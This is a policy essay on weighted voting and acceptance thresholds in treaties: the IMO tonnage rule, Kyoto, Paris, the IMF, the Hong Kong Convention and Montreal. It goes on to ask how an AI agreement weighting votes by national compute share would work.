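On 4 December governments put off adoption of the IMO Net-Zero Framework until October 2027. To adopt the weaker version then, they must first approve it in April, according to Arab News. The original text also remains available, but Schuler considers its adoption increasingly unlikely (*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, 2026).

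### The tonnage on each side

Published accounts of the October 2025 vote give the totals but name only some of the governments on each side. Herbert's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*, from a ship-design consultancy, lists 13 former supporters of the framework that "either supported the adjournment or abstained", but does not always make clear which of the two each government did. The table combines these accounts with ANAVE's tonnage figures for January 2026, about ten weeks after the vote.

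| Government | Share of world gross tonnage | Position on the one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 17.5% | For, or abstained |
| Panama | 13.8% | For, or abstained |
| Marshall Islands | 11.4% | Unclear |
| China with Hong Kong | 11.2% | For |
| Singapore | 8.0% | First suggested it; probably for |
| Malta | 5.4% | Accounts differ |
| Bahamas | 3.2% | For, or abstained |
| Japan | 2.1% | Abstained |
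| Greece | 1.9% | Abstained |

Malta's position is uncertain because Herbert includes it among the 13, while Lloyd's List says EU countries voted against the delay and names only Greece and Cyprus as exceptions.

If Liberia, Panama and Singapore all voted with China for the delay, those four votes represented 50.5% of the world's tonnage. Russia, which also voted for it, would add almost another 1%, and the Bahamas and Malta, if they did the same, would bring the total to about 60%. If instead Liberia and Panama abstained, and the Bahamas and Malta did not vote for the delay, China, Singapore and Russia would account for only about 20%. The United States, Saudi Arabia and India were also in favour, but their registers are small and would change these totals very little.

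The side that opposed the delay had much less tonnage. The EU states other than Greece and Cyprus have at most 13% of the world fleet, or less than 8% if Malta abstained. If the Marshall Islands voted with them, the total would still be only about a quarter, and Brazil's fleet would hardly change it. This would have been a serious problem under explicit acceptance, which would have required the accepting parties to have half of world tonnage. But under tacit acceptance, the supporters needed no tonnage as long as enough states with large registers did not object.

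### Could the opponents have reached half?

The four governments in the 50.5% group could have defeated an adopted framework if all of them had objected and IMO had counted Hong Kong's ships as China's. Their combined tonnage would have passed the threshold by about 8 million GT, and Russia and a few other opponents would have added a little more.

In practice, China was unlikely to object. The Maritime Executive listed it among the framework's open supporters just before the vote, and Carbon Brief still counted it among them in December 2026. China seems to have voted for a delay because of the timing or the risk of provoking Washington, not because it rejected the framework.

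Singapore did not seem to be preparing to send IMO an objection either. It told the October session that IMO needed more time and faced a choice "between unity and division". A year later it helped Japan lead the informal talks on a compromise.

Without China, the opponents would have needed another large register. Liberia, Panama and Singapore together have 39.3% of the tonnage, and adding the Marshall Islands would take them just past half. But Pacific island states generally wanted a stronger climate measure than the framework, and their delegates walked out in protest at the delay. The Marshall Islands' registry serves many of the same kinds of shipowners as Liberia's, which could have given its government a reason to object, though there is no good evidence that it would have.

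Liberia, Panama and Singapore could also have reached 51.9% without China or the Marshall Islands if Malta, the Bahamas, Japan and Greece had joined them. But Japan and Greece, which only abstained in the vote on a delay, would have had to take the much stronger step of trying to stop the framework for everyone.

The governments that opposed the framework most consistently into 2026 were the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Liberia, Panama and Argentina. Together they have less than 40% of world tonnage, most of it from Liberia and Panama. So they could not have blocked the framework on tonnage by themselves, and the governments that could have brought them to 50% had not said they would object.

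Even if a government disliked the framework, its vote to adjourn is weak evidence that it would later object. The vote carries little risk, commits the government to nothing and leaves it free to support a revised text. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that delegates disagreed about whether a vote for delay meant opposition to adoption. To object, the government would have to make a separate decision in its capital months later.

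The state count may have been the more realistic danger. Only 36 objections would have been enough at the time, and 57 governments had voted for the delay, although an unknown number of them were not parties. But 36 was still 20 more than the number of governments that had voted against the framework in April.

### Did supporters fear later objections?

The Maritime Executive is the only one of these accounts to connect the adjournment with the tonnage threshold, and it quotes no delegate giving that as a reason. It also says the meeting voted at the suggestion of IMO's Secretariat, whereas Lloyd's List, BIMCO and several others attribute the motion to Saudi Arabia. The article may still be right about the mood at the meeting, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about relying on it alone for what supporters were thinking.

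The fear that large flag states would object after adoption does not explain the supporters' behaviour very well. If that had been their main concern, a year's delay to win those states over should have been attractive. Instead, 49 governments voted against the delay, and Brazil, which wanted an immediate vote on adoption, argued that adjourning amounted to "saying no to the measures". The governments that accepted a delay to avoid a weak victory may have reasoned differently, but they don't appear to have said so publicly.

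The framework's supporters had a more immediate reason to worry about the two-thirds vote. Herbert describes the opposition as close to the one-third it needed to defeat adoption. Atchison (2025), in *IMO*, similarly reports that neither side looked likely to win a majority. If only the 49 governments that opposed adjournment had voted for adoption, 25 votes against would have defeated the framework, fewer than half of the 57 that had supported adjournment. When adoption is that uncertain, supporters have little need to consider the objection period.

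The threshold also cannot easily explain why support fell between April and October. The objection rule stayed the same and the fleets changed only slightly, while the American campaign grew much stronger. Baltic Exchange quotes Tristan Smith, a shipping and energy researcher at UCL, who linked the changes of position to well-publicised American threats, including tariffs. *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, also describes support weakening amid such threats.

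The American campaign seems to have aimed at votes more than tonnage. If the United States had wanted to assemble half of the world's fleet, it would have concentrated on a few large registers. Seas At Risk describes extensive lobbying of national capitals and individuals, and the number of delegations rose from 103 in April to 127 in October. The 24 extra delegations could make a large difference when each state has one vote, but most states have too few ships to affect a tonnage count much. Supporters were presumably mobilising governments too, so the increase can't all be attributed to American lobbying.

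Some governments also had doubts about the framework unrelated to the threats. Several delegations told the meeting they were reluctant to adopt a charge on emissions while the guidelines on fuel certification, biofuels and financial rewards were unfinished. Cleaner fuels were scarce and expensive, and nobody could say precisely how the fund would spend its money. In the weeks before the session, a group of leading shipping companies, including major Greek and tanker firms, broke with the shipowners' associations that supported the framework.

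The shipowners' change of position may explain part of what the large flag states did. Liberia and Panama depend on fees from such owners, so they could have turned against the framework for commercial reasons, without any plan to use their tonnage. Unfinished guidelines are a less convincing explanation for governments that had voted yes in April, because the guidelines were unfinished then too. These motives are hard to separate from American pressure, since a government that gives in to a threat has good reason to cite a technical concern instead.

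The concessions of 2026 do not closely match tonnage either. Liberia and Panama wanted to remove the fund, and the December text would weaken it, which partly supports the view that large registers have extra influence. But Carbon Brief traces the option to invest instead of paying into the fund to a group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq, which do not have large registers. Supporters would have had little reason to accommodate those two if they had been bargaining mainly to prevent a veto by tonnage. They did need votes, however, and oil producers had shown that they could gather votes.

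### The fight over procedure

The proposal for explicit acceptance is much better evidence that governments bargain with acceptance rules in mind. Opponents who were sure of objections from 36 states, or from states with half of the world's tonnage, would have had less reason to demand a procedure that let them block an amendment by doing nothing.

Delegations also had a respectable argument of principle for explicit acceptance. The framework would collect large sums of money from shipowners, which MARPOL amendments do not normally do, and a government might reasonably want its parliament to agree to that before being bound. A delegation could therefore have supported the proposal without calculating which side it would help.

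Governments were mainly fighting over whether silence should count as acceptance, not over the tonnage figure. Both procedures include a test based on half of the world's tonnage, and the opponents wanted to change the treatment of silence but did not propose to change that test. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that fear of large flag states decides what IMO adopts, but the evidence for it is stronger, because governments debated the issue openly and came close to a vote.

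The issue is likely to return in October 2027. BIMCO stressed that the committee never decided to use explicit acceptance, so the October session set no precedent, and it wants any revised framework to use the tacit procedure. In November 2026 several delegations argued that mandatory contributions fall outside Annex VI, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that MARPOL could accommodate a charge if the parties chose to include one. If the delegations' argument prevailed and governments put the charge in a new annex instead, MARPOL would require explicit acceptance, so opponents would not have to win a vote on the procedure.

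## How other treaties weight states by their stake

A stake weight is a number, such as tonnage or emissions, that gives some states more say because they have more of the regulated activity. The tonnage count has apparently never defeated an amendment, so shipping offers little evidence of what happens when a stake weight decides an outcome, but other agreements offer more. Russia's share of emissions once let it decide whether the Kyoto Protocol on climate change would take effect. Votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are based on financial contributions, which gives the United States a veto.

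| Agreement | Measure of stake | Requirement | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals | Two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least 50% of all parties' consumption | Changing the required cuts |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's emissions | Entry into force |
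| Hong Kong Convention, 2009 | Gross tonnage and ship recycling volume | 15 states with at least 40% of world tonnage, and recycling volume of at least 3% of their own fleets | Entry into force |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Greenhouse gas emissions as last reported | 55 parties with at least 55% of world emissions | Entry into force |
| IMF | Votes based mainly on financial contributions | 85% of all votes | Major decisions |

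Under all five rules, supporters have to reach the threshold. A state with a large weight can therefore help block a decision by doing nothing, whereas under the tonnage count in SOLAS and MARPOL it has to object.

### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's future

The Kyoto Protocol limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. According to the United Nations treaty database, it could enter into force only after 55 parties to the UN climate convention had ratified it. Those parties had to include industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

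The conference that adopted the Kyoto Protocol also fixed each country's weight. In the official table, published by the climate convention's secretariat (UNFCCC), the emissions of the industrialised (Annex I) countries total 13,728 million tonnes. The protocol could enter into force only if the countries ratifying it accounted for at least 55% of that total, or 7,551 million tonnes, so countries with more than 45% could block it by not ratifying.

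At first no country could block the Kyoto Protocol alone. It needed ratification by industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had the largest share, 36.1%, followed by Russia with 17.4% and Japan with 8.5%. In 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew American support. American emissions still counted in the total, so the treaty needed 55% from countries that had only 63.9% between them. Any country with more than 8.9% could now block it, and only Russia had that much.

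| Industrialised countries staying out | Share of the rest | Enough for entry into force? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.89% | Yes |
| United States, Japan | 55.34% | Yes |
| United States, Japan, Denmark | 54.97% | No |
| United States, Russia | 46.49% | No |

Russia was the only country that could block the treaty alone. Japan fell short by 47 million tonnes, which is less than Denmark emitted. (The 15 countries then in the European Union had 24% between them, so they could also have blocked it as a group, but they had no wish to.)

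UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes Russian ratification as vital after the American withdrawal. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. For over three years after the withdrawal, Russia, with about a sixth of the emissions counted toward the threshold, could have demanded concessions in return for ratifying, even though the drafters had set the threshold so that no single country could block entry into force.

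### A wider count for the Paris Agreement

For the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments kept the Kyoto Protocol's two thresholds, 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but counted the emissions of all countries instead of only industrialised ones. This made the largest shares smaller. The UNFCCC listed China at 20.1%, the United States at 17.9%, the EU's members at 12.1% together, Russia at 7.5% and India at 4.1%.

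States with more than 45% of emissions could again block entry into force. China and the United States together had 38%, so they would have needed another large emitter, such as Russia, which would have brought them to 45.5%. If the United States had stayed out, as it did with Kyoto, other countries with slightly more than 27.1% could have blocked the agreement. China could not have done so alone, but China and Russia together had 27.6%.

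To enter into force, the Paris Agreement needed ratification by at least 55 parties, together accounting for at least 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions. According to Bioenergy International, 60 parties had ratified by 21 September 2016, enough to meet the first condition. By 5 October, 74 parties with 58.82% of emissions had ratified, which met the second. The agreement entered into force on 4 November, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2016), less than 11 months after its adoption. In UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016), the head of the climate secretariat called the speed "unprecedented in recent experience".

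The wider count only partly explains why Paris entered into force faster than Kyoto. Kyoto imposed limits on industrialised countries, whereas Paris lets each government set its own emissions target, so governments had less reason to hold out in 2016. Both treaties required 55%, so the comparison still shows that Kyoto's problem came from the distribution of weights as well as the threshold.

### A veto with a sixth of the votes

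The IMF, which lends to countries in financial crisis, gives its members votes mainly in proportion to their quotas. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* describes quotas as permanent financial contributions based largely on the relative size of each economy. Some major decisions require 70% of the votes and others 85%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, a briefing for the US Congress.

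In April 2017 the United States had 831,407 votes, or 16.53% of the total, as listed in the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). The total was therefore about 5.03 million, and an 85% majority needed about 4.275 million. All the other members together had about 4.198 million, which left them 77,000 votes short. (Higher figures for the American share, around 17.4%, appear to refer to quotas instead of votes.)

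The United States' veto depends as much on the threshold as on its share of the votes. If the IMF had required 83%, the other members could have outvoted the United States. With a threshold of 70%, blocking takes more than 30% of the votes. The United States, Japan and China had 28.8% between them, so they would have needed a fourth member to block a decision, and Belgium's 1.3% would have been just enough.

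*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites a 2002 study by Leech, who found that the United States had much more power in the IMF than its share of the votes. Leech also thought that the 85% requirement severely limited the IMF's ability to make decisions.

The American score on a power index falls steeply as the required majority rises, because a higher threshold makes blocking easier for every other member as well as for the United States. In 2017, Japan and China together were less than three percentage points short of a veto under an 85% rule. If the IMF required unanimity, its smallest member could block a decision as easily as the United States could.

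Voting shares have also lagged behind changes in the world economy. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but in 2017 it had only 6.09% of the votes. If votes matched output exactly, China would also have more than 15% and its own veto, so the outdated weights have helped to keep the United States the only country with one.

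The United States has also been underrepresented, but by choice. It let its share fall so that new members could join, while reducing its financial commitment and keeping enough votes for the veto. China did not choose to be underrepresented, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many observers see its frustration as one reason it created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. A government that cannot get more weight in one organisation may put its money into another.

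### Two kinds of stake in ship recycling

The Hong Kong Convention sets standards for dismantling old ships, which can contain hazardous materials. It needed both large flag states, whose ships would have to carry inventories of those materials, and countries such as Bangladesh and India, whose yards break up the ships. The drafters therefore made its entry into force depend on both the tonnage of the member states' fleets and the volume of ships they recycle.

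To enter into force, the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling needed at least 15 states with 40% of the world's gross tonnage (Article 17, in Centre for International Law, *2009 HK Convention For Safe and Environmentally Sound Ship Recycling*, 2009). Those states also needed a combined recycling capacity of at least 3% of their own fleets' gross tonnage. Each state's capacity was the most it had recycled in any one of the previous ten years.

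The recycling condition depended on the size of the parties' own fleets, so a large flag state that joined helped to meet the tonnage condition but increased the recycling volume that the group needed.

Bangladesh and Liberia joined the Hong Kong Convention on the same day in June 2023, together completing the conditions for its entry into force. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023) puts the 22 parties' share of world tonnage at 45.81% and their recycling volume at 23.8 million GT, or 3.31% of their combined fleets. Those fleets therefore totalled about 720 million GT, and the required recycling volume was 3% of that, or about 21.6 million GT.

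If the Marshall Islands, with about 11% of the world fleet and no major recycling yards, had also joined that day, the parties' fleets would have grown to about 900 million GT and the recycling requirement to about 27 million GT. The group would then have failed to meet the recycling condition because one more large shipping state had joined.

In fact the Marshall Islands joined later, when it could no longer delay the convention's entry into force. The convention took effect in June 2025, 16 years after its adoption. By then it had 24 parties, including the four major recycling countries (Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Türkiye), and they held 57.15% of world tonnage, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force*.

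Neither kind of stake matters when the parties amend the annex. Article 18 uses tacit acceptance, much as MARPOL does, but an amendment fails only if more than one-third of the parties object, which means nine of the 24. Liberia's objection counts the same as Serbia's, and the four recycling countries alone cannot block a change to the rules for their own yards, though each can exempt itself by objecting.

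Governments negotiated this rule in the same organisation as MARPOL, more than 35 years later. Their choice suggests that a shipping treaty can attract large flag states without giving them a tonnage-based veto over amendments, although the convention's slow start makes it an awkward model.

### Why Montreal dropped its consumption count

The Montreal Protocol requires governments to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its original amendment rule, in *Article 2* (UN Environment Programme), allowed the parties to tighten the required cuts by consensus. As a last resort, they could do so by a two-thirds vote if those in favour represented at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals.

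Under the Montreal Protocol, decisions called adjustments bind every party, whereas a MARPOL party can exempt itself by objecting. The fairness argument for giving extra weight to large consumers of controlled substances was therefore stronger than the equivalent argument for states with large fleets.

The 1987 text also used shares of consumption to protect a future cut. From July 1998, industrialised parties had to reduce their consumption of the main CFCs to half the 1986 level. The parties could cancel this step only by a two-thirds vote representing at least two-thirds of consumption. Relaxing the treaty therefore required support from a larger share of consumption than tightening it did, and countries with slightly more than a third of consumption could have preserved the cut. Under SOLAS and MARPOL, by contrast, the tonnage threshold is the same whether an amendment tightens or loosens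 the rules.

In 1990 governments abandoned the 50% consumption test for adjustments. The new rule, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), still requires two-thirds of those voting, but it adds a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. (The treaty's definition covers only developing countries that consume less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person each year.)

The negotiators did not write their reason into the amendment. Most likely, it was that they needed developing countries to join and stay. These countries had little weight under the old test because they consumed so little, but their future growth could have cancelled out everybody else's cuts. The same amendment created a fund to help pay their costs, promised them access to technology and added their needs to the preamble.

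Industrialised countries also had a reason to drop the test, whether or not they thought of it. The amendment required them to stop consuming some of the chemicals by 2000 and another by 2005, but gave developing countries ten more years. During those ten years, almost all consumption of those chemicals would have been in developing countries, so they would have held most of the weight in any vote that still counted consumption.

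The new rule protects whichever group is smaller. If 40 industrialised and 20 developing countries vote, the 40 could pass an adjustment alone under a simple two-thirds rule, but they now also need 11 developing countries. If 120 developing countries vote instead of 20, they could reach two-thirds without any industrialised country, but they now need 21 of the 40. In this second case, the separate majority for developing countries has no effect, because 60 opponents among them would already prevent a two-thirds vote.

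### Choices for drafters

A weight can measure harm, capacity or contribution. Emissions and CFC consumption measure harm, so weighting votes by them gives the most influence to the governments whose cooperation the treaty needs most. But if drafters use current figures, a country that cuts its emissions faster than others loses influence. Tonnage and recycling volume measure capacity, which is closer to how much regulated activity a government would have to supervise. IMF quotas measure contribution. They give members a reason to pay, but leave poor countries with few votes even when the organisation's decisions affect them most.

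Drafters also have to choose between fixing the weights and updating them. With fixed weights, governments know in advance how much each ratification will count, and no state can gain weight by changing its behaviour later. But the figures can soon become misleading. Russia's emissions fell as its industry shrank sharply after the Soviet Union collapsed, but it kept its 1990 weight under Kyoto. Ukraine had no weight in the emissions test because it had not submitted its figures in time for the 1997 table.

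The Paris table used the latest figures that governments had reported, but China's was from 2005, India's from 2000 and Tanzania's from 1990. The UNFCCC warned that the total was not an accurate estimate of world emissions. The old figures mattered little because countries had to meet the condition only once. Even if China's emissions had been 50% higher than the table showed, its share would have been about 27%, and China and the United States together would still have been just short of the 45% needed to block.

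Errors matter more when a rule applies to every future decision, as the tonnage count and the IMF's votes do. Tonnage totals change automatically when ships change flag, which keeps them current but lets shipowners shift tonnage between states. IMF members have to renegotiate their quotas, and changing them takes 85% of the votes, so the United States can block a change that would end its veto. Even an agreed change can take years. Members could not begin paying the increases from the IMF's 14th quota review, agreed in 2010, until a related amendment entered into force in January 2016, according to the IMF. The US Congress did not approve the reform until December 2015.

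If supporters must hold *T*% of a fixed total, and the states willing to take part hold *p*%, any one of those states can block alone when its share is greater than *p* − *T*. No state could block Kyoto alone while *p* was 100, but when the United States left, *p* fell to 63.9 and Russia had a veto. Drafters can test a proposed threshold by removing the largest holder and checking whether the next largest could then block alone, a test that Paris passes and Kyoto fails.

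The IMF avoids this problem because it counts only its members' votes. If the United States had left in 2017 and the other members' votes had stayed the same, Japan's share would have risen from 6.2% to 7.4%, well below the 15% it would need for a veto. But when only members count, a group can reach its threshold while the most important country stays outside.

A second count, by number of states, can protect governments with little weight, but the protection varies greatly. The Paris Agreement needed 55 of the climate convention's 197 parties to enter into force, so a few large emitters could not bring it into force by themselves. But 143 parties would have had to hold back to block it on numbers alone. Under the Montreal Protocol's present rule, half of the developing countries voting, or half of the others, can block an adjustment however little they consume. The IMF gives every member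 the same small number of basic votes on top of its quota-based votes, which barely changes the balance. Montenegro had 2,069 votes in 2017, including its basic votes, or about 0.04% of the total.

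## Computing power as the weight in an AI agreement

If governments copied the tonnage count into an AI agreement but counted computing power instead of ships, the United States could defeat any amendment alone, while all other governments together could not. About 72% of the computing power of AI chips delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, whereas the largest ship register, Liberia's, has 17.5% of the world's gross tonnage.

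### What existing proposals use compute for

No published proposal appears to weight votes, objections or ratifications in an AI agreement by each state's compute, the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI systems. An obscure one may exist, but the case for such a rule is essentially inferred from the shipping conventions.

Draft treaties often mention compute, usually as something to limit. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes the same basic design in other proposals, which set a threshold for training compute and regulate the systems that exceed it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give a figure for the amount of computation above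 which they would ban training. The figures range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Such a limit applies to every party alike and doesn't give any party's objection more weight.

Drafters use criteria other than computing power to settle who decides. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would give each member of an Executive Council a veto over the agreement's technical body. It leaves governments to negotiate who sits on the council, but treats both the United States and China as indispensable. Under another draft, *Article III* from If Anyone Builds It, a conference of all parties would elect an Executive Council and revise the treaty's annexes on the council's recommendation.

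The closest thing to a compute weight is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The project would follow the model of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, and governments would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would have 52%, and eight other founding members would share 15%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

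The author chose 52% to reflect American dominance in AI and to make the project acceptable to Washington, but warned that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The weights measure investment, as the IMF's do, and apply to votes in favour of a decision. The plan is still a useful comparison because its author wanted to constrain the United States, yet concluded that it would have to hold a majority.

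### The case for a compute count

Computing power has some of the qualities that made tonnage appealing to the drafters of SOLAS and MARPOL. AI chips are physical objects, and companies install them by the thousand in buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. The AI Index (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A count could therefore start with TSMC's output and trace the chips to their buyers. Nobody could count a country's research talent or unpublished techniques in the same way.

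The argument about coverage is also stronger for AI than for ships. If the United States rejected a safety rule, the rule would apply to at most 28% of the world's compute. Better lifeboats help even if only half the fleet has them, but a rule meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system fails if one well-equipped state is exempt.

Accepting states would also have a weaker substitute for port inspection. A ship has to call at foreign ports, but a developer in an objecting state can train an AI system without sending anything across a border. Other governments could keep the developer's products out of their markets, and Forethought's plan would exclude from AI-related trade any country that refuses to stop training the most advanced systems. These measures would reduce the developer's income, but the system would still exist.

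However, many of the rules an AI agreement might include do not depend on universal coverage. If 100 governments agreed that companies must test an AI system before selling it to hospitals, patients in those countries would benefit even if the United States objected. A compute count would let the United States stop those governments from adopting the rule under the agreement, even though the United States would already be exempt as an objector.

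The remaining argument is that a guaranteed power to block might persuade a reluctant government to join. An American government would have some reason to value this power, because American companies sell AI services worldwide and would have to follow local rules in foreign markets. But that is also a reason for other governments to refuse to grant it.

A compute count would offer China very little. With about 10% of the world's compute, China would be further from a veto than Panama is under the tonnage count, even though the 2025 draft treaty treats Chinese membership as essential. China is reportedly frustrated with its small share of IMF votes, which suggests it might object to a small share here too. A compute count might make joining more attractive to the United States, the other indispensable state, but less attractive to China.

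Poorer countries would probably oppose using compute as the weight too, because almost all of them would have a negligible share of it. After the First World War, weighted voting spread through organisations that regulated commodity trade, and developing countries campaigned against it in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*.

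### How much compute each country has

The newest national estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. In October 2026 it introduced a database that uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where AI chips have gone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power of these chips has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including chips made in China.

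*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), explains that customs records are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, uses the same data to put the share at 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 72% in 2025.

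This database has largely replaced an older count by site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) listed individual computing clusters and added up their performance by country. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the listed performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, which maintains the list. The list covers only about 10 to 20% of global cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, a website that reuses the data. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

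Epoch AI also counts chips by owner, and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The share owned by all American companies must be higher, because others, such as xAI, also own large numbers of chips.

China's share is less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's computing power at the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk compares this with a world total of 20 million, which would give China 14%, with a range of 9 to 24%.

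| Source | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips delivered since 2022, by country | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Known clusters, by location | About 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips, by owner | At least 71% | Not given |
| ChinaTalk | Chips that Chinese users own or rent | Not given | About 14% |

The American figures are close together even though the methods have different weaknesses. Customs records can miss chips that smugglers later move, and a list of clusters misses unpublicised sites. Epoch AI produced most of the estimates, so they are not fully independent, but an error large enough to put the United States below half is unlikely.

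### One veto and no others

On the October 2026 figures, a half-share rule like the one for tonnage would work very differently for compute:

| | Gross tonnage | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Largest holder | Liberia, 17.5% | United States, 72% |
| Second largest holder | Panama, 13.8% | China, about 10% |
| Fewest governments that can block | 4 | 1 |
| Share of everyone except the largest holder | 82.5% | 28% |
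| Could everyone else block together? | Yes | No |

On the Banzhaf index, the United States would have all the power and every other state would have none. China would have no more say through the compute count than a country with no AI chips. If the agreement also copied the state count, other governments could still block an amendment with objections from about a third of the parties, but their compute would not help them.

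Other countries would need undisclosed compute equal to 44% of the recorded total to bring the American share down from 72% to 50%. If the recorded total is 20 million H100-equivalents, they would need almost 9 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Even if the recorded figures wrongly counted all 1.6 million as American, the true US share would be 64%.

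The United States is also unlikely to lose its veto soon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15% of the world's compute, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%, leaving 69% for the United States. The forecast is speculative, but Chinese growth alone would bring the American share down to half only if it were several times faster than the forecast assumes.

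Weighting entry into force by compute would be even more restrictive. If an agreement needed ratification by states with half of the world's compute, it could not take effect without the United States. The United States would have this veto even if no other state withdrew, whereas Russia could block the Kyoto Protocol only because the United States had withdrawn.

Drafters could instead count only the members' compute, as the 1988 Load Lines Protocol does with tonnage. With the United States outside, China would hold about 36% of the remainder, and no state would have a veto. Several governments would have to combine, roughly as in shipping. But if the United States joined, it would again hold 72%, and the other members' shares would no longer affect the result. Existing members would therefore have a reason to keep the United States out, even though its participation matters most.

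### Location, ownership and use

Each ship flies one state's flag, and its tonnage counts toward that state's total even when the owner is based elsewhere. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to decide whether to count computing power toward the state where the chips are, where their owner is based or where their user is based.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show how much a country's links to the AI supply chain through its companies can differ from those through its territory. They divide the chain into 137 elements and record which countries are connected to each. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the chain, but operations on Swiss territory account for only one. Vietnam's companies are linked to one position, while its territory hosts four. They point out that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself.

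A planned campus in Abu Dhabi is a good test. In 2025 Epoch AI listed it at five gigawatts, more than twice the planned size of Meta's largest confirmed American project at the time. G42, an Emirati company, was to build and operate it in partnership with several American companies. One gigawatt was for Stargate UAE, and Epoch AI listed OpenAI's Stargate venture as its owner and OpenAI as its user.

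If the agreement counted compute by location, the whole campus would count toward the United Arab Emirates' total. If it counted by owner, Stargate UAE would count as American, and the rest of the campus would depend on who bought the chips. If it counted by user, Stargate UAE would also count as American, unless the drafters treated OpenAI's customers, who could be anywhere, as the users.

Location is the best candidate for an equivalent to a ship's flag. The Emirati government can send inspectors to the building, enforce its own laws there and cut off the electricity, so it could carry out many of the duties an agreement might impose. But it might not be able to decide what OpenAI trains. The American government also has influence, because it regulates the company and controls exports of the chips, but a count by location would give it no weight for this.

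Counting computing power by owner would give more weight to the states where the owning companies are based, but owners often do not run the AI systems. Epoch AI notes that most developers of the most advanced systems don't own the chips they use. At one site in Abilene, Texas, the plan in 2025 was for Oracle to lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All three companies are American, so the arrangement would not affect any state's weight. A similar chain of contracts across borders could shift weight from one state to another even if the chips stayed in place.

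Use is closest to what a safety agreement would be meant to regulate, but it is also the hardest to measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes separate estimates for the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Such estimates would be much harder to make for the thousands of businesses that rent chips by the hour. A user could also change its country on paper by signing the contract through a foreign subsidiary.

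Under a half-share rule, the choice between counting compute by location, owner or user would make no difference to the United States, which has most of the compute by location and by ownership and is home to the developers with the most compute. The choice would matter to other states only if the American share fell or the threshold changed. China, for example, would gain weight from a count by user because its companies rent chips abroad, while a count by location would give that weight to the states hosting the chips.

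All three counts would give little weight to the states that supply the industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status complicates any agreement, as the 2025 draft treaty acknowledges. Hong Kong's ships raise a similar difficulty under MARPOL. Forethought's plan makes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members because the chip supply chain depends on them. These countries could do more to slow the growth of AI than many countries with larger data centres.

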